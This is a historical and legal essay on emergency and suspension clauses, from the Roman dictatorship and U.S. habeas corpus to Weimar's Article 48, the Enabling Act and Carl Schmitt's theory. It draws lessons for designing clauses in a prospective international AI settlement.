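# Emergency powers and suspension clauses: how they have been used to overturn entrenched orders, and what an AI settlement could do differently

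## What emergency clauses are and why an entrenched order has them

An entrenched order is a set of rules deliberately made harder to change than ordinary law, such as a constitution or a binding treaty. Rules written for ordinary times can get in the way during a war, an epidemic or an insurrection, so most constitutions and many treaties contain an emergency clause, which gives someone extra powers or relaxes limits during a declared crisis. A typical clause specifies who may declare the crisis, what condition must hold first (the trigger), and who may do what afterwards.

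The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *State of Emergency* that about nine in ten constitutions have explicit emergency provisions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, and 99 were under one at the beginning of May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt study constitutions rather than ordinary statutes because a government can often rewrite a statute as soon as trouble starts, so the statute hardly binds it.

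A clause that lets leaders set rules aside in a crisis also gives them a way to escape those rules. Leaders have used emergency clauses to escape limits they could never have removed by amendment. The most famous case is Germany, where rule by decree under Article 48 of the 1919 constitution helped to end the republic. Escaping an order's obligations while appearing to follow its rules is defection, and it is harder to detect than an open breach. The drafters of an AI settlement (a lasting agreement, among states or between states and developers, on how advanced AI may be built and used) would have to decide whether to include an emergency clause, and on what terms.

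### Suspension and derogation

A suspension clause is an emergency clause that lets someone temporarily set aside a named right or rule. The United States Constitution, for example, forbids suspending habeas corpus except "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion" when public safety may require it. Habeas corpus is the court order that makes a jailer bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention.

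The habeas corpus clause sets no time limit on a suspension. The Heritage Foundation's *The Habeas Corpus Clause* recounts that Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed a twelve-month limit in 1787, like the one already in the Massachusetts constitution, but the convention adopted Gouverneur Morris's wording, which had none. Georgia and the two Carolinas voted against allowing suspension under any circumstances. James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked when a suspension would ever be necessary, given that judges could already refuse bail on grounds of public safety. His question applies to emergency clauses generally, because ordinary law may already be flexible enough to deal with an emergency.

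The clause also doesn't say who may suspend the writ of habeas corpus. The National Constitution Center notes that most readers think only Congress can. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln suspended the writ near railway lines in Maryland without asking Congress, and Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the president had no such power. Congress authorized suspension by statute in March 1863, nearly two years later.

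*Four Cases When the Writ of Habeas Corpus Was Suspended* (Bomboy, 2025) counts four U.S. suspensions: during the Civil War, in part of South Carolina in 1871 against the Ku Klux Klan, in two Philippine provinces in 1905, and in Hawaii after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In May 2025 a reporter asked Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, about suspending the writ for immigration enforcement. Miller said that the Constitution allowed it in time of invasion and that the administration was "actively looking at" the option. Once an official can apply the word "invasion" to migration, it works as a judged trigger, one that depends on someone's opinion that danger exists, even though it sounds like a measured trigger, one that depends on a quantity or event others can check.

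Treaties have a counterpart called derogation, a lawful, declared and temporary departure from a treaty obligation. The standard model is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains how the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets the article. Before a state derogates, it must face a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and it must have officially proclaimed that emergency. Each measure may go only as far as the situation strictly requires in duration, territory and substance. The state must also immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has departed from and why.

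Some rights stay in force whatever happens. Article 4 puts these beyond derogation:

- the right to life
- the bans on torture and slavery
- the ban on imprisoning people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract
- the ban on retroactive criminal punishment
- the right to recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

The committee gives two reasons for the list. Some of the rights are so fundamental that international law allows no exceptions to them. Others are included because "it can never become necessary" to suspend them in an emergency. For example, jailing people for debt does not help a country fight a war. A drafter can use the second reason as a test, and protect a rule if suspending it would not make any plausible crisis easier to handle.

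The committee also goes beyond the treaty's own list. In its view, a state that derogates must still let prisoners ask a court to rule on their detention, which is roughly the protection that the American clause allows Congress to suspend. Like Wilson, the committee thinks a state should generally be able to handle a natural catastrophe or a violent demonstration without derogating, by using the restrictions on movement and assembly that the treaty already permits.

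States have complied inconsistently, even with the simple duty to give notice of an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee has sometimes learned of one only while examining a state's regular report.

### The Roman dictatorship

The oldest known emergency clause was a custom, since the Roman Republic had no written constitution. Two consuls, elected for a year, normally led the state. In a crisis the Senate advised them to name a dictator, and one of them did so. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, describes the limits. A consul could name almost anyone, but not himself. The dictator was given a specific task, most often to lead a military campaign, but sometimes only to hold an election while both consuls were away. His term ended when the task was done or after six months, whichever came first.

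The dictator's power had other limits. The other magistrates stayed in office, and a dictator could propose laws to the voting assemblies but could not make them alone. He also had no control over the tribunes of the plebs, officials who were charged with protecting the common people and could obstruct other magistrates. The army was a citizen militia, and six months was too short for a dictator to win its personal loyalty. Devereaux counts about 85 terms between 501 and 202 BC and no seizures of power. The early part of that record is less certain because Romans began to write history long after the events, but this is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

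Cincinnatus is the famous example. Livy (1912), in *Ab urbe condita*, says the general resigned on the sixteenth day from a dictatorship "conferred upon him for six months". Livy adds that Cincinnatus would have left sooner but stayed for a criminal trial, which the tribunes did not dare obstruct because they feared the dictator. Even the model case therefore includes a small use of the power for something other than the war.

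Historians disagree about whether the six-month limit was a firm rule. According to a 2022 review of *Dictator*, Mark Wilson's history of the office, some dictators served longer, and in practice they were limited by the duty to resign once their task was complete. Only one of the 66 cases Wilson examines involved a dictator who tried to outstay his mandate. If Wilson is right, dictators were restrained less by the six-month limit than by their narrow task and their isolation among institutions that kept running.

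### Machiavelli's argument

Machiavelli made the case for the office of dictator in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of the *Discourses on Livy* written between 1514 and 1519. Later defenders of emergency powers still rely on his argument.

Republics act slowly because no council or magistrate can do much alone, and getting many people to agree takes time. Some dangers do not allow that time. A republic with no lawful fast procedure must then either keep its rules and be ruined or break them to survive. Breaking them does harm even when the reasons are good and the republic survives, because people get used to seeing rules broken for good ends, and someone will later use the same excuse to break them for bad ones. So a republic should write a fast emergency procedure into its laws beforehand.

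The argument's weak point is its assumption that only unlawful exceptions breed bad habits, since lawful ones set precedents too. Machiavelli knew the obvious counterexample, that Rome's first tyrants held the title of dictator, but he replied that their power had not come from the title: "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". On this view, long military commands destroyed the Republic, and the ambitious would have found another title without this one. Devereaux reaches much the same conclusion five centuries later, noting that Sulla and Caesar each marched on Rome before becoming dictator.

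Machiavelli's defence of the dictatorship depends on the term being short, on the dictator being unable to take authority from the Senate or the people or make new institutions, and on the Roman people not yet being corrupt. If any of these conditions is missing, his conclusion no longer follows. The chapter is a strong argument for having some emergency procedure, but a much weaker one for trusting whatever procedure a country has.

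The United States had a suspension clause in 1861, but Lincoln still acted first and asked a special session of Congress for approval afterwards. This suggests that a written exception does not remove Machiavelli's dilemma if the text doesn't specify who may use it.

### Why the clause becomes the cheapest way out

A hypothetical parliament with 300 seats illustrates the problem. Amending the constitution takes 200 votes, but the prime minister can declare an emergency with a signature, and extending it beyond the first month takes 151 votes.

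The governing party holds 160 seats and wants to close hostile newspapers, which the constitution forbids. Amending the constitution takes 200 votes, so the party would need 40 more from the parties that the newspapers support. An emergency requires only a signature today and 151 votes next month, which the party has with nine to spare. While the emergency lasts, the rights it suspends are protected by a threshold of 151 votes instead of 200.

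An entrenched rule is therefore only as hard to escape as the easiest route around it. Raising the amendment threshold from 200 to 250 would not protect the newspapers, because the emergency route would still be open and would look better by comparison.

Two limits can make emergency powers a less attractive way around entrenched rules. If a court can strike down a declaration made without a real crisis, signing one is no longer enough to secure the powers. An emergency is also supposed to end, while an amendment lasts. Repeated renewal erodes that difference, so the rule for ending an emergency matters a great deal.

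Suppose the drafters choose between two rules. Under the first, an emergency lasts until 151 members vote to end it. Under the second, it ends after a month unless 151 members vote to renew it. Both rules require a majority of the 300 members, so if everyone votes, the outcomes differ only in an exact tie. But if enough members don't vote that neither side reaches 151, the emergency continues under the first rule and ends after a month under the second.

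| Situation | Lasts until 151 vote to end it | Ends unless 151 vote to renew it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 support it, 140 oppose it | Continues | Continues |
| 150 support it, 150 oppose it | Continues | Ends |
| 120 support it, 130 oppose it, 50 stay away | Continues | Ends |
| Parliament cannot meet | Continues | Ends |

The third row is realistic because a member who votes to end an emergency takes the blame if an attack follows, so staying away is tempting. Each absence helps the government under the first rule and the opposition under the second. The last row matters more, because emergency powers may include the power to arrest members or close the building. A government that shuts parliament prolongs its powers under the first rule but loses its legal basis for them within a month under the second. If the head of government can also veto a vote to end the emergency, the first rule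 is weaker still, because the opposition then needs enough votes to override the veto.

Under the second rule, known as automatic expiry or a sunset, the powers could lapse just when the country needs them, because a real catastrophe can keep parliament from meeting to renew them.

### Three kinds of abuse

A government can abuse emergency powers by inventing a crisis, prolonging a real one, or using the powers to change the permanent rules. A safeguard against one of these abuses can be useless against another. Roman history includes an example of each.

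Romans used an invented crisis to misuse the dictatorship before anyone used it to seize power. In 352 BC, Gaius Julius Iulus became dictator, officially to fight a war. By the Roman account, the real purpose was to get two patricians elected as consuls, although the law reserved one of the places for a plebeian. His term was one of about 85 in which no dictator seized power, so that record does not show that nobody misused the office. To guard against false crises, an emergency clause needs a trigger that someone other than the declarer can check.

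Caesar shows how emergency powers can be prolonged. He started the civil war of 49 BC and held the dictatorship through repeated renewals until early 44 BC, when he became dictator for life. A checkable trigger would not have helped much at the start, because the war was real. Preventing prolonged emergency rule requires an end date and a renewal vote that the holder of the power does not control.

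Sulla did the most lasting kind of damage by rewriting the permanent rules, which earlier dictators could not do. In 82 BC, while his soldiers slaughtered opponents nearby, an assembly made him dictator with no time limit and a task that no dictator had ever had, "for reforming the constitution of the Republic". He could make law by decree and was immune from the tribunes. He later resigned, which would satisfy any expiry rule, but his laws remained in force and undoing them took further legislation. To guard against this kind of abuse, an order needs a list of things that nobody may do while an emergency is in force, including amending the constitution.

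Real cases often mix the three. When a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in 1930, shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president, he used the real emergency to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and he went on to rule for decades. Bjørnskov and Voigt also find that, across countries, governments take longer to return to normal when a declaration gives the executive more additional power.

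## Germany, 1919 to 1933: rule by decree under Article 48

Germany became a republic in November 1918, as it lost the First World War, and adopted a new constitution in August 1919. Voters elected a parliament, the Reichstag, by proportional representation, and the chancellor who led the government needed its confidence. Voters also elected a president to a seven-year term. The Deutsches Historisches Museum calls the president a "substitute emperor" whom the drafters intended as a counterweight to parliament.

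Article 48 gave the president emergency powers. The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used them against uprisings and during the currency collapse of 1923. His successor, the former field marshal Paul von Hindenburg, let a series of chancellors use them in place of legislation.

### The text of Article 48

The article has five paragraphs in the Constitute Project's English text of the 1919 constitution:

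1. If a state (a *Land*, such as Prussia or Bavaria) failed in its duties under national law, the president could compel it with the armed forces.
2. If "the public safety and peace are seriously disturbed or threatened", the president could take the measures needed to restore them, with the army's help if necessary. For this purpose he could temporarily suspend seven named rights.
3. The president had to inform the Reichstag immediately of any such measures and revoke them if the Reichstag demanded it.
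4. When delay was dangerous, a state government could take similar temporary measures in its own territory. The president or the Reichstag could make it revoke them.
5. "An Imperial statute shall provide the details."

The seven rights were personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property.

Article 48 had a judged trigger. A threat to public order was enough, and the president decided whether there was one. He needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister, but he also appointed and dismissed them. The article set no end date. The Reichstag needed only a simple majority to revoke a measure, but the measure stayed in force until it did so. The drafters had picked the weaker of the two rules that the hypothetical parliament of 300 chose between.

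Under the empire, a formal "state of siege" had handed executive power to military commanders, and most people disliked how rigidly it worked during the First World War. *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000) explains that Article 48 was therefore meant to be flexible, so it dropped the old terms and required no formal proclamation. The drafters had also deliberately left out any power to legislate by decree, but in practice Article 48 was used for this because its word "measures" was broad enough to cover a tax.

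The law required by Article 48's fifth paragraph should have supplied the missing limits. The cabinet asked the interior ministry for a draft in June 1919, before the constitution was finished, but nothing came of it, and historians have yet to establish why. That summer the justice ministry instead wrote a model decree, which officials used as a substitute for the law. Its ready-made paragraphs suspended the seven rights, transferred executive power to the defence minister, raised criminal penalties and set up special courts. A later attempt to pass the law failed in the calmer mid-1920s, partly because Hindenburg resisted any limit on his powers. During the debate on the 1930 budget, the Reichstag adopted a committee resolution on passing the law (Reichstagsprotokolle, entry *Ausnahmezustand*), but it never passed the law itself.

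### How Article 25 weakened the Reichstag's check

Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, "but only once upon the same ground". An election had to follow within sixty days, and the new Reichstag had to meet within thirty days of the election. Germany could therefore go up to three months without a sitting parliament to demand that a decree be revoked. A standing committee was supposed to guard the Reichstag's rights between sessions, but it had only the powers of an investigating committee.

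The phrase "only once upon the same ground" did little to restrain a president, since he could usually find a new ground.

The constitution's other checks on the president were harder to use. The Reichstag could, by a two-thirds vote, ask the voters to remove him, but if they refused, he counted as re-elected and the Reichstag was automatically dissolved. It could also accuse him before the High Court, but this required the same majority as a constitutional amendment. Revoking a decree took only a simple majority, but the president could respond by dissolving the Reichstag.

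### Ebert's emergencies, 1919 to 1924

Ebert's early decrees were mostly local. By 1921 he had signed more than a dozen that both suspended rights and transferred executive power, usually in response to far-left unrest. Some covered a single rural district, and one covered the city of Breslau. At first the army took charge, but after commanders drew wide criticism for their conduct in the fighting of spring 1920, Ebert began to appoint civilian commissioners instead.

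On 26 September 1923, Ebert put the whole country under a military state of emergency, the only nationwide one before 1933. The government had just called off its resistance to the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, and Bavaria had declared its own emergency. That October, Ebert sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia, where Communists had joined the state governments.

Parliament had some influence even during this emergency. Earlier decrees had usually included a safeguard from a 1916 law, which required that detainees see a judge by the day after their arrest and allowed them a lawyer. The decree of September 1923 left it out. After many complaints about detentions and a motion from the Social Democrats in the Reichstag, the government restored the safeguard around the end of the year. The emergency ended in February 1924, although the interior minister kept a narrower power to suspend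 rights for another eight months.

Ebert's governments sometimes replaced a decree with an ordinary statute. After the murder of Foreign Minister Walther Rathenau in June 1922, Ebert issued decrees to protect the republic, and within weeks the Reichstag turned them into a law.

The Reichstag itself also delegated powers through enabling acts, which let the cabinet legislate for a limited time. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists twelve such acts between 1914 and 1933. The two main acts of 1923 passed with only 24 and 8 votes against. The Social Democrats made sure that the October act left working hours and social insurance benefits to parliament. According to the historian Stibbe, the centrist parties preferred a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms to giving the military full powers, and saw it as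 a way to strengthen parliamentary democracy.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* says that Ebert gave the powers back after a short time each time he used them. That is broadly fair, but he also left behind standard paragraphs that civil servants knew how to use and that the public had often seen used.

### July 1930: revoked, dissolved, reissued

The last government with a parliamentary majority fell in March 1930 in a dispute over how to fund unemployment benefits. Hindenburg then appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party, who led a minority cabinet and needed to close a budget deficit. Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*, a chronology, gives the votes that followed:

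- On 16 July the Reichstag rejected Brüning's finance bill by 256 votes to 193, and Hindenburg enacted a modified version as a decree under Article 48.
- On 18 July the Reichstag voted by 236 to 221 to annul the decree.
- Brüning immediately had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag, and then issued the measures again as a new decree, once more with changes.

No president had previously used Article 48 to enact a bill that the Reichstag had voted down. Paragraph 3 required the president to revoke a measure if the Reichstag demanded it, but did not forbid him to issue a similar one afterwards. Because the Reichstag had been dissolved, it could not demand that he revoke the second decree. The election took place on 14 September, 58 days after the dissolution and within the 60-day limit.

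The election brought large gains for the Nazis and the Communists. Brüning still faced a hostile majority, as the teaching sheet *Die Endphase der Weimarer Republik* notes, but he governed by decree until Hindenburg withdrew his support at the end of May 1932.

The Reichstag could still have revoked the decrees, but after one dissolution, the threat of another was enough to protect them. On 6 December 1930 it voted on motions to repeal a new package of austerity measures. The Social Democrats, who had led the revolt in July, voted against repeal because, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*, it could have led to another dissolution. The Reichstagsprotokolle record that the motions failed by 292 votes to 254, so they would have passed if twenty members had changed sides.

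### Counting the decrees

The usual yearly figures compare laws that the Reichstag passed with decrees that the president issued under Article 48:

| Measure | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidential decrees | 5 | 44 | 60 |
| Laws the Reichstag passed | 98 | 34 | 5 |
| Days the Reichstag sat | 94 | 41 | 13 |

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum also gives 60 decrees for 1932, while another count has 66. On either count, by 1932 the president was issuing at least twelve decrees for every law parliament passed.

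Comparisons with Ebert need more care. Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents on the last enabling act, counts 136 emergency decrees from 1919 to 1923 and, separately, six enabling acts. The museum counts 63 uses of Article 48 in 1923 and 1924. Both periods include 1923, so the two figures cannot be added together.

Ebert issued more decrees under Article 48 than the 109 Hindenburg issued between 1930 and 1932, but these counts don't reflect how much the decrees varied in scope. An early decree might suspend rights in one rural district for a few weeks, whereas the decree of 6 October 1931 on finance, the economy and political violence took up 32 pages of the national law gazette. The number of laws the Reichstag passed and the number of days it sat are probably better measures of its decline, because they show how little it was still doing.

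### Prussia, 20 July 1932

Prussia, by far the largest state, had its own police and an elected government led by Social Democrats. On 20 July 1932 the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a decree Hindenburg had signed to remove that government and put Prussia under a national commissioner. A second decree placed Berlin and the surrounding province under military emergency for just under a week, in case anyone resisted.

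The Prussian ministers went to court instead. Papen could base his case on either of two paragraphs of Article 48. Paragraph 1 required Prussia to have failed in its duties, which a court can test against the law, while paragraph 2 required only that public safety be disturbed or threatened.

The State Court in Leipzig ruled on 25 October 1932, 97 days after the takeover. It found that Prussia had not violated its duties, so paragraph 1 did not justify the takeover. However, it accepted that Prussia had failed to guarantee public security, so the commissioner could stay under paragraph 2. The old ministers kept only some of their powers. The court may have meant this as a compromise, but the national government kept control of Prussia, because the vaguer condition in paragraph 2 allowed most of what the court had rejected under the fairly definite condition in paragraph 1.

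On 6 February 1933, a week after Hitler became chancellor, another decree took from the Prussian ministers the powers that the court had left them. Hitler's government already controlled the Prussian police, because Papen had taken them over for the national government half a year earlier.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hitler came to office on 30 January 1933 through the president's ordinary power to appoint a chancellor. His first important decree under Article 48, on 4 February, restricted newspapers and public meetings. Officials had drafted most of it under Papen the previous November.

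On the evening of 27 February, six days before an election, a fire broke out in the Reichstag building. Nazi leaders blamed the Communists. The cabinet discussed a draft decree twice the next day, and Hindenburg signed it that evening. The decree had three main parts.

Its first section suspended all seven rights "until further notice". The second let the national government take over a state's powers if that state failed to take the measures needed to restore order, and the national government would judge whether it had failed. Other sections imposed heavier penalties, including death for arson and several other crimes.

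Raithel and Strenge compared the texts and found that the fire decree's suspension of rights repeated the standard wording of the 1919 model decree, including "until further notice". Historians had long treated the suspension as a sharp break with earlier practice. The fire decree also left out the detainee's right to see a judge, but so had the decree of September 1923, for three months, and the Berlin decree of July 1932. Raithel and Strenge thus corrected an influential claim by Arnold Brecht, a former senior official who had worked on Ebert's decrees. Writing in exile in 1944, Brecht had argued that the fire decree was the first since 1916 to leave out this right.

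The power over the states was the main novelty. Earlier civilian emergencies had covered particular regions and worked through named commissioners, but this one applied nationwide and let the cabinet act directly. Even Papen, now vice-chancellor, objected in cabinet and proposed that the president decide when to take over a state. He settled for changing "interior minister" to "national government", which made almost no difference.

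The familiar wording made the decree look less alarming. Newspapers compared it with the emergency of 1923, and some reported that the government had decided against a state of emergency because the army was not involved. Hindenburg telegraphed the worried premier of Bavaria that he intended only a special decree against Communist activity. The decree's preamble also gave its purpose as defence against Communist violence, but the authorities soon stretched this to cover church groups and opponents of vaccination.

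The police, with the Nazi party's paramilitary SA as auxiliaries, used the decree to arrest Communists and Social Democrats without charge. In the weeks after the election of 5 March, the government used the decree's second section to force out state governments that the Nazis did not yet control. Article 48 allowed only a temporary suspension, but no independent body was left to enforce that limit, and the seven rights stayed suspended until the regime fell in 1945.

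### The Enabling Act

After the fire decree, Hitler still needed Hindenburg's signature for further decrees, and the Reichstag could in theory demand their repeal. The Enabling Act of 24 March 1933 let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag or the president, including laws that departed from the constitution.

The Enabling Act relied on the constitution's amendment procedure, which required two-thirds of Reichstag members to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour. Hitler's coalition had won only a narrow majority on 5 March, so he needed votes from other parties, above all the Centre Party, to which he made a series of promises.

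The Reichstag passed the act by 444 votes to 94 on 23 March, in the Kroll Opera House in Berlin. The government had shut out all 81 elected Communists. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were missing, most of them in custody or exile. SA and SS men had beaten one so badly that he was in hospital. Otto Wels, the party's chairman, told the chamber that the government could take its opponents' freedom and lives but not their honour. All 94 Social Democrats who attended voted no, and every other party present voted yes.

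Adding the 81 Communists and the 26 missing Social Democrats to the 538 votes cast gives 645, close to the full membership. To show how much the exclusions changed the result, we assume in the table that all 107 would have voted no.

| Case | Votes for | Votes cast | Share for | Two-thirds reached? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actual vote | 444 | 538 | 83% | Yes |
| Excluded and missing members also vote | 444 | 645 | 69% | Yes |
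| Actual attendance, but the 72 Centre members vote no | 372 | 538 | 69% | Yes |
| Excluded and missing members also vote, and the Centre votes no | 372 | 645 | 58% | No |

With the Centre's support, the act would have passed even if every elected member had been in the chamber. But the government had weakened the Centre's ability to block it by removing 107 opponents beforehand. In the third case the act passes with only 13 votes to spare, so the smaller parties could still have defeated it by joining the Centre. None of these members were choosing freely, because with the seven rights suspended they could expect no legal protection afterwards.

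The government had also prepared for a boycott. If the Centre and the Social Democrats had both stayed away, only 372 members would have been present, too few for an amendment. The coalition therefore changed the Reichstag's rules so that absent members could count as present. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages attribute the two-thirds majority to this change, but the numbers support Morsey's point that the government did not need the new rule on the day, because enough members came.

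The official title of the Enabling Act of 1933, the Law to Remedy the Distress of People and Reich, reused a phrase from the enabling act of December 1923. Like earlier acts, the 1933 act had an expiry date, 1 April 1937, which made it look like another temporary delegation of power. The act of October 1923 had let the cabinet depart from the constitution's basic rights, but the 1933 act went further and let it change the constitution itself.

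The regime renewed the Enabling Act three times. The Reichstag, where the Nazis were by then the only party, renewed it on 30 January 1937 and again on 30 January 1939. Hitler extended it by his own decree on 10 May 1943. The Allies repealed it after the war.

Automatic expiry failed here because the government had four years to remove everyone who might have refused a renewal, and it needed only a few months. The limits on Ebert's governments had worked while opposition parties in parliament could still campaign, publish and vote.

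### Did Article 48 destroy the republic?

The strongest evidence against Article 48 is that it let governments rule without parliament until people stopped expecting parliament to govern. Morsey argues that the decrees and enabling acts had accustomed the public to the Reichstag being sidelined or sidelining itself. Article 48 was also the legal basis for taking over the Prussian police and for the mass arrests before the vote on the Enabling Act.

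The usual reply is that parliament had already failed. The majority coalition collapsed in March 1930, before Brüning issued any decree. The members who annulled his budget decree in July included Social Democrats, Communists, Nazis and conservative nationalists, who could never have formed a government together. They could not have passed a budget of their own, and the state still had to raise money during a depression.

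The argument that parliamentary failure excuses rule by decree is hard to answer for 1932, but it is much weaker for the summer of 1930, when the Reichstag was still passing laws regularly. Only 15 votes separated the two sides on 18 July, so Brüning needed just eight members to change their minds. Without Article 48 he would have had to bargain for their votes or resign, but the article let him refuse to compromise, and his government made no serious attempt to negotiate. The dissolution then brought on an election more than a year and a half early, in the middle of an economic crisis, and no stable majority was possible in the new Reichstag. Rule by decree therefore caused some of the parliamentary failure that is supposed to excuse it.

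Ebert's presidency suggests that the wording of Article 48 was not the only cause of the collapse of parliamentary rule. He had the same powers during crises that were at least as violent, and parliament survived them. Hindenburg distrusted parliamentary government and had little reason to restore it.

Hitler did not become chancellor through Article 48. In late 1932 Papen planned to keep him out of power by declaring a military state of emergency, but gave up after an army study cast doubt on whether the army could enforce it. In January 1933 Papen's successor, Kurt von Schleicher, also considered an emergency, but Hindenburg refused and appointed Hitler. A president willing to use the article then might have delayed Hitler's dictatorship, but emergency rule could itself have become a dictatorship.

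The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum concludes that Article 48 "did not solely bring about the collapse", and that seems right. The article did not create the divisions in the Reichstag, but it let a chancellor ignore them as long as the president supported him. It later gave Hitler the means to turn an ordinary appointment into a dictatorship. Article 48 was most dangerous when combined with Article 25, because the president could issue a decree and dissolve the parliament that objected to it.

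West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, reflected both explanations. It sharply reduced the president's powers and allowed parliament to remove a chancellor only if a majority had already agreed on a successor. Detailed emergency rules followed only in 1968.

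## Carl Schmitt's claim that no rule can bind the emergency, and the replies

The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) wrote about Article 48 during most of the Weimar Republic, and people still argue about emergency powers largely in his terms. Someone has to decide when an emergency exists. Schmitt thought no rule could control that decision, so whoever makes it stands above the constitution. If he was right, careful triggers and expiry dates are mostly wasted effort, and the only thing worth settling is who holds the power.

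From 1915 until July 1919, Schmitt worked for the army in Munich, where he helped administer martial law. He was there when communists proclaimed a soviet republic and troops put it down.

### Two kinds of dictator

Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1921, English translation 2014) distinguishes two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator holds a commission to deal with a particular danger and suspends the constitution to save it. The Roman dictators fit this description, and Lincoln defended his wartime measures in much the same terms. A sovereign dictator uses his power to remove the existing constitution and make a new one possible.

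Schmitt derived sovereign dictatorship from constituent power, so he did not regard it as mere force. He took from the French revolutionary writer Emmanuel Sieyès the idea that a people can always give itself a new constitution, and that no existing constitution can take that power away. Schmitt's main example is a national assembly that meets after a revolution. It holds unlimited power until the new constitution takes effect, and then its dictatorship ends. Schmitt wrote, "Either sovereign dictatorship or constitution; the one excludes the other," in an appendix on Article 48 that began as a 1924 lecture.

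On these definitions Ebert was a commissarial dictator, and Hitler became a sovereign one with the Enabling Act. But the distinction depends on what the dictator intends, so the two kinds can look identical on the first day. The Reichstag Fire Decree, for example, suspended rights in wording that officials had used since 1919. To keep a commissarial dictatorship from becoming a sovereign one, a drafter therefore needs a rule whose breach is easier to observe than the dictator's intentions, such as a ban on permanent legal changes during the emergency.

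### The argument of 1922

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922, in English 1985) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he means a danger so extreme that the state suspends its whole legal order to meet it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list in advance what emergencies will look like or what it will take to end them.
2. No rule can therefore settle whether a given situation is an emergency, so someone must decide.
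3. Legal rules work only in normal conditions, so whoever decides whether conditions are normal also decides whether the rules apply.
4. That person therefore stands above the rules and is the real sovereign, whatever the constitution says.

*Political Theology* went further than Schmitt's book of the year before. The legal scholar Ulrich Preuß, in Meierhenrich and Simons's *The Oxford Handbook of Carl Schmitt* (2016), points out that the commissarial dictator of the earlier book had to meet a standard, which was to restore the normal situation that the constitution presupposed. In *Political Theology* the sovereign decides what counts as normal, so there is no independent standard to judge him by.

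Nobody can foresee every emergency. The drafters of the Weimar Constitution in 1919 could hardly have described the currency collapse of 1923. But a rule can limit the government's response without describing the crisis. For example, a rule that every detainee must see a judge by the next day works equally well in a flood, a war or a bank run.

Schmitt also shifts between meanings of "exception". He admits that not every emergency decree is one, since a true exception involves unlimited authority and the suspension of the entire order. If an exception is by definition something no rule can cover, his claim is trivially true. But that doesn't show that any real crisis fits the definition, and most do not. Ebert's decrees for single cities and rural districts, for example, left nearly all German law in force.

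Schmitt is also right that someone must decide, but courts and officials decide unclear cases every day under rules that give them the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* makes this objection by separating rules about what to do from rules about who decides. A legal system can name the person whose decision is final, and people may have to obey that decision even when it is wrong, but this doesn't mean the person has any authority beyond what the rule gave.

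Schmitt answered that legal rules need normal conditions: "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos." His argument depends mostly on this premise, which looks false as a general claim. The laws of war and emergency clauses apply only in abnormal conditions. In the 1932 court case over Prussia, the lawyer Hans Peters told the court that legal rules exist precisely for when difficulties arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in many Western democracies nobody can suspend the whole legal order. These countries may be badly prepared for an extreme crisis, but it would be odd to conclude that they have no law. The entry therefore takes Schmitt to be claiming that law without a sovereign behind it lacks legitimacy, a different claim that needs its own defence.

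Even someone who grants the first three steps can reject the last. Deciding that an emergency exists is separate from deciding what to do about it, how long to go on and whether it is over. Schmitt assigns all these decisions to the same person. Yet he concedes in the same chapter that time limits, mutual control and a list of permitted powers would make the question of sovereignty less important. He insists only that they would not eliminate it, which a constitutional drafter can accept.

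### What Schmitt said about Article 48

One sentence in the second paragraph of Article 48 let the president take necessary measures, and another let him suspend the rights in seven articles. Most German constitutional lawyers read the list as a limit on the whole power, so the president could override only those seven articles. Schmitt read it as a limit only on which rights the president could suspend. In Schmitt's view, the president could otherwise take any measure he thought necessary, even one that conflicted with other articles. Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, explains that Schmitt relied partly on the drafting history. Different committees had written the two sentences, and a late change to the first had made the connection between them misleading.

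Schmitt still thought the president was a commissarial dictator, who could not lawfully use Article 48 to abolish the constitution or even amend its text. He also thought an emergency measure lacked the lasting effect of a legal act, so a civil servant whom the president removed by decree kept his legal status.

The appendix to *Dictatorship* treats the president's wide powers as a stopgap, to last only until the Reichstag passed the detailed law that the fifth paragraph required. Schmitt even set out what such a law could contain:

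- a narrower trigger, such as war or riots, in place of any serious threat to public order
- a formal declaration of the emergency, which some German states left to parliament
- a full list of the powers the dictator may use
- a fixed period after which the measures lapse automatically
- control by parliament, and appeals to a court against individual measures

He thought an ordinary statute could do most of this without amending the constitution, and that requiring war or riots as a trigger would have ruled out a large part of the measures taken since 1919. He also warned that a parliament that kept postponing the law was handing over its power without admitting it. But he wanted some flexibility, so that the state would not "perish in 'legality'".

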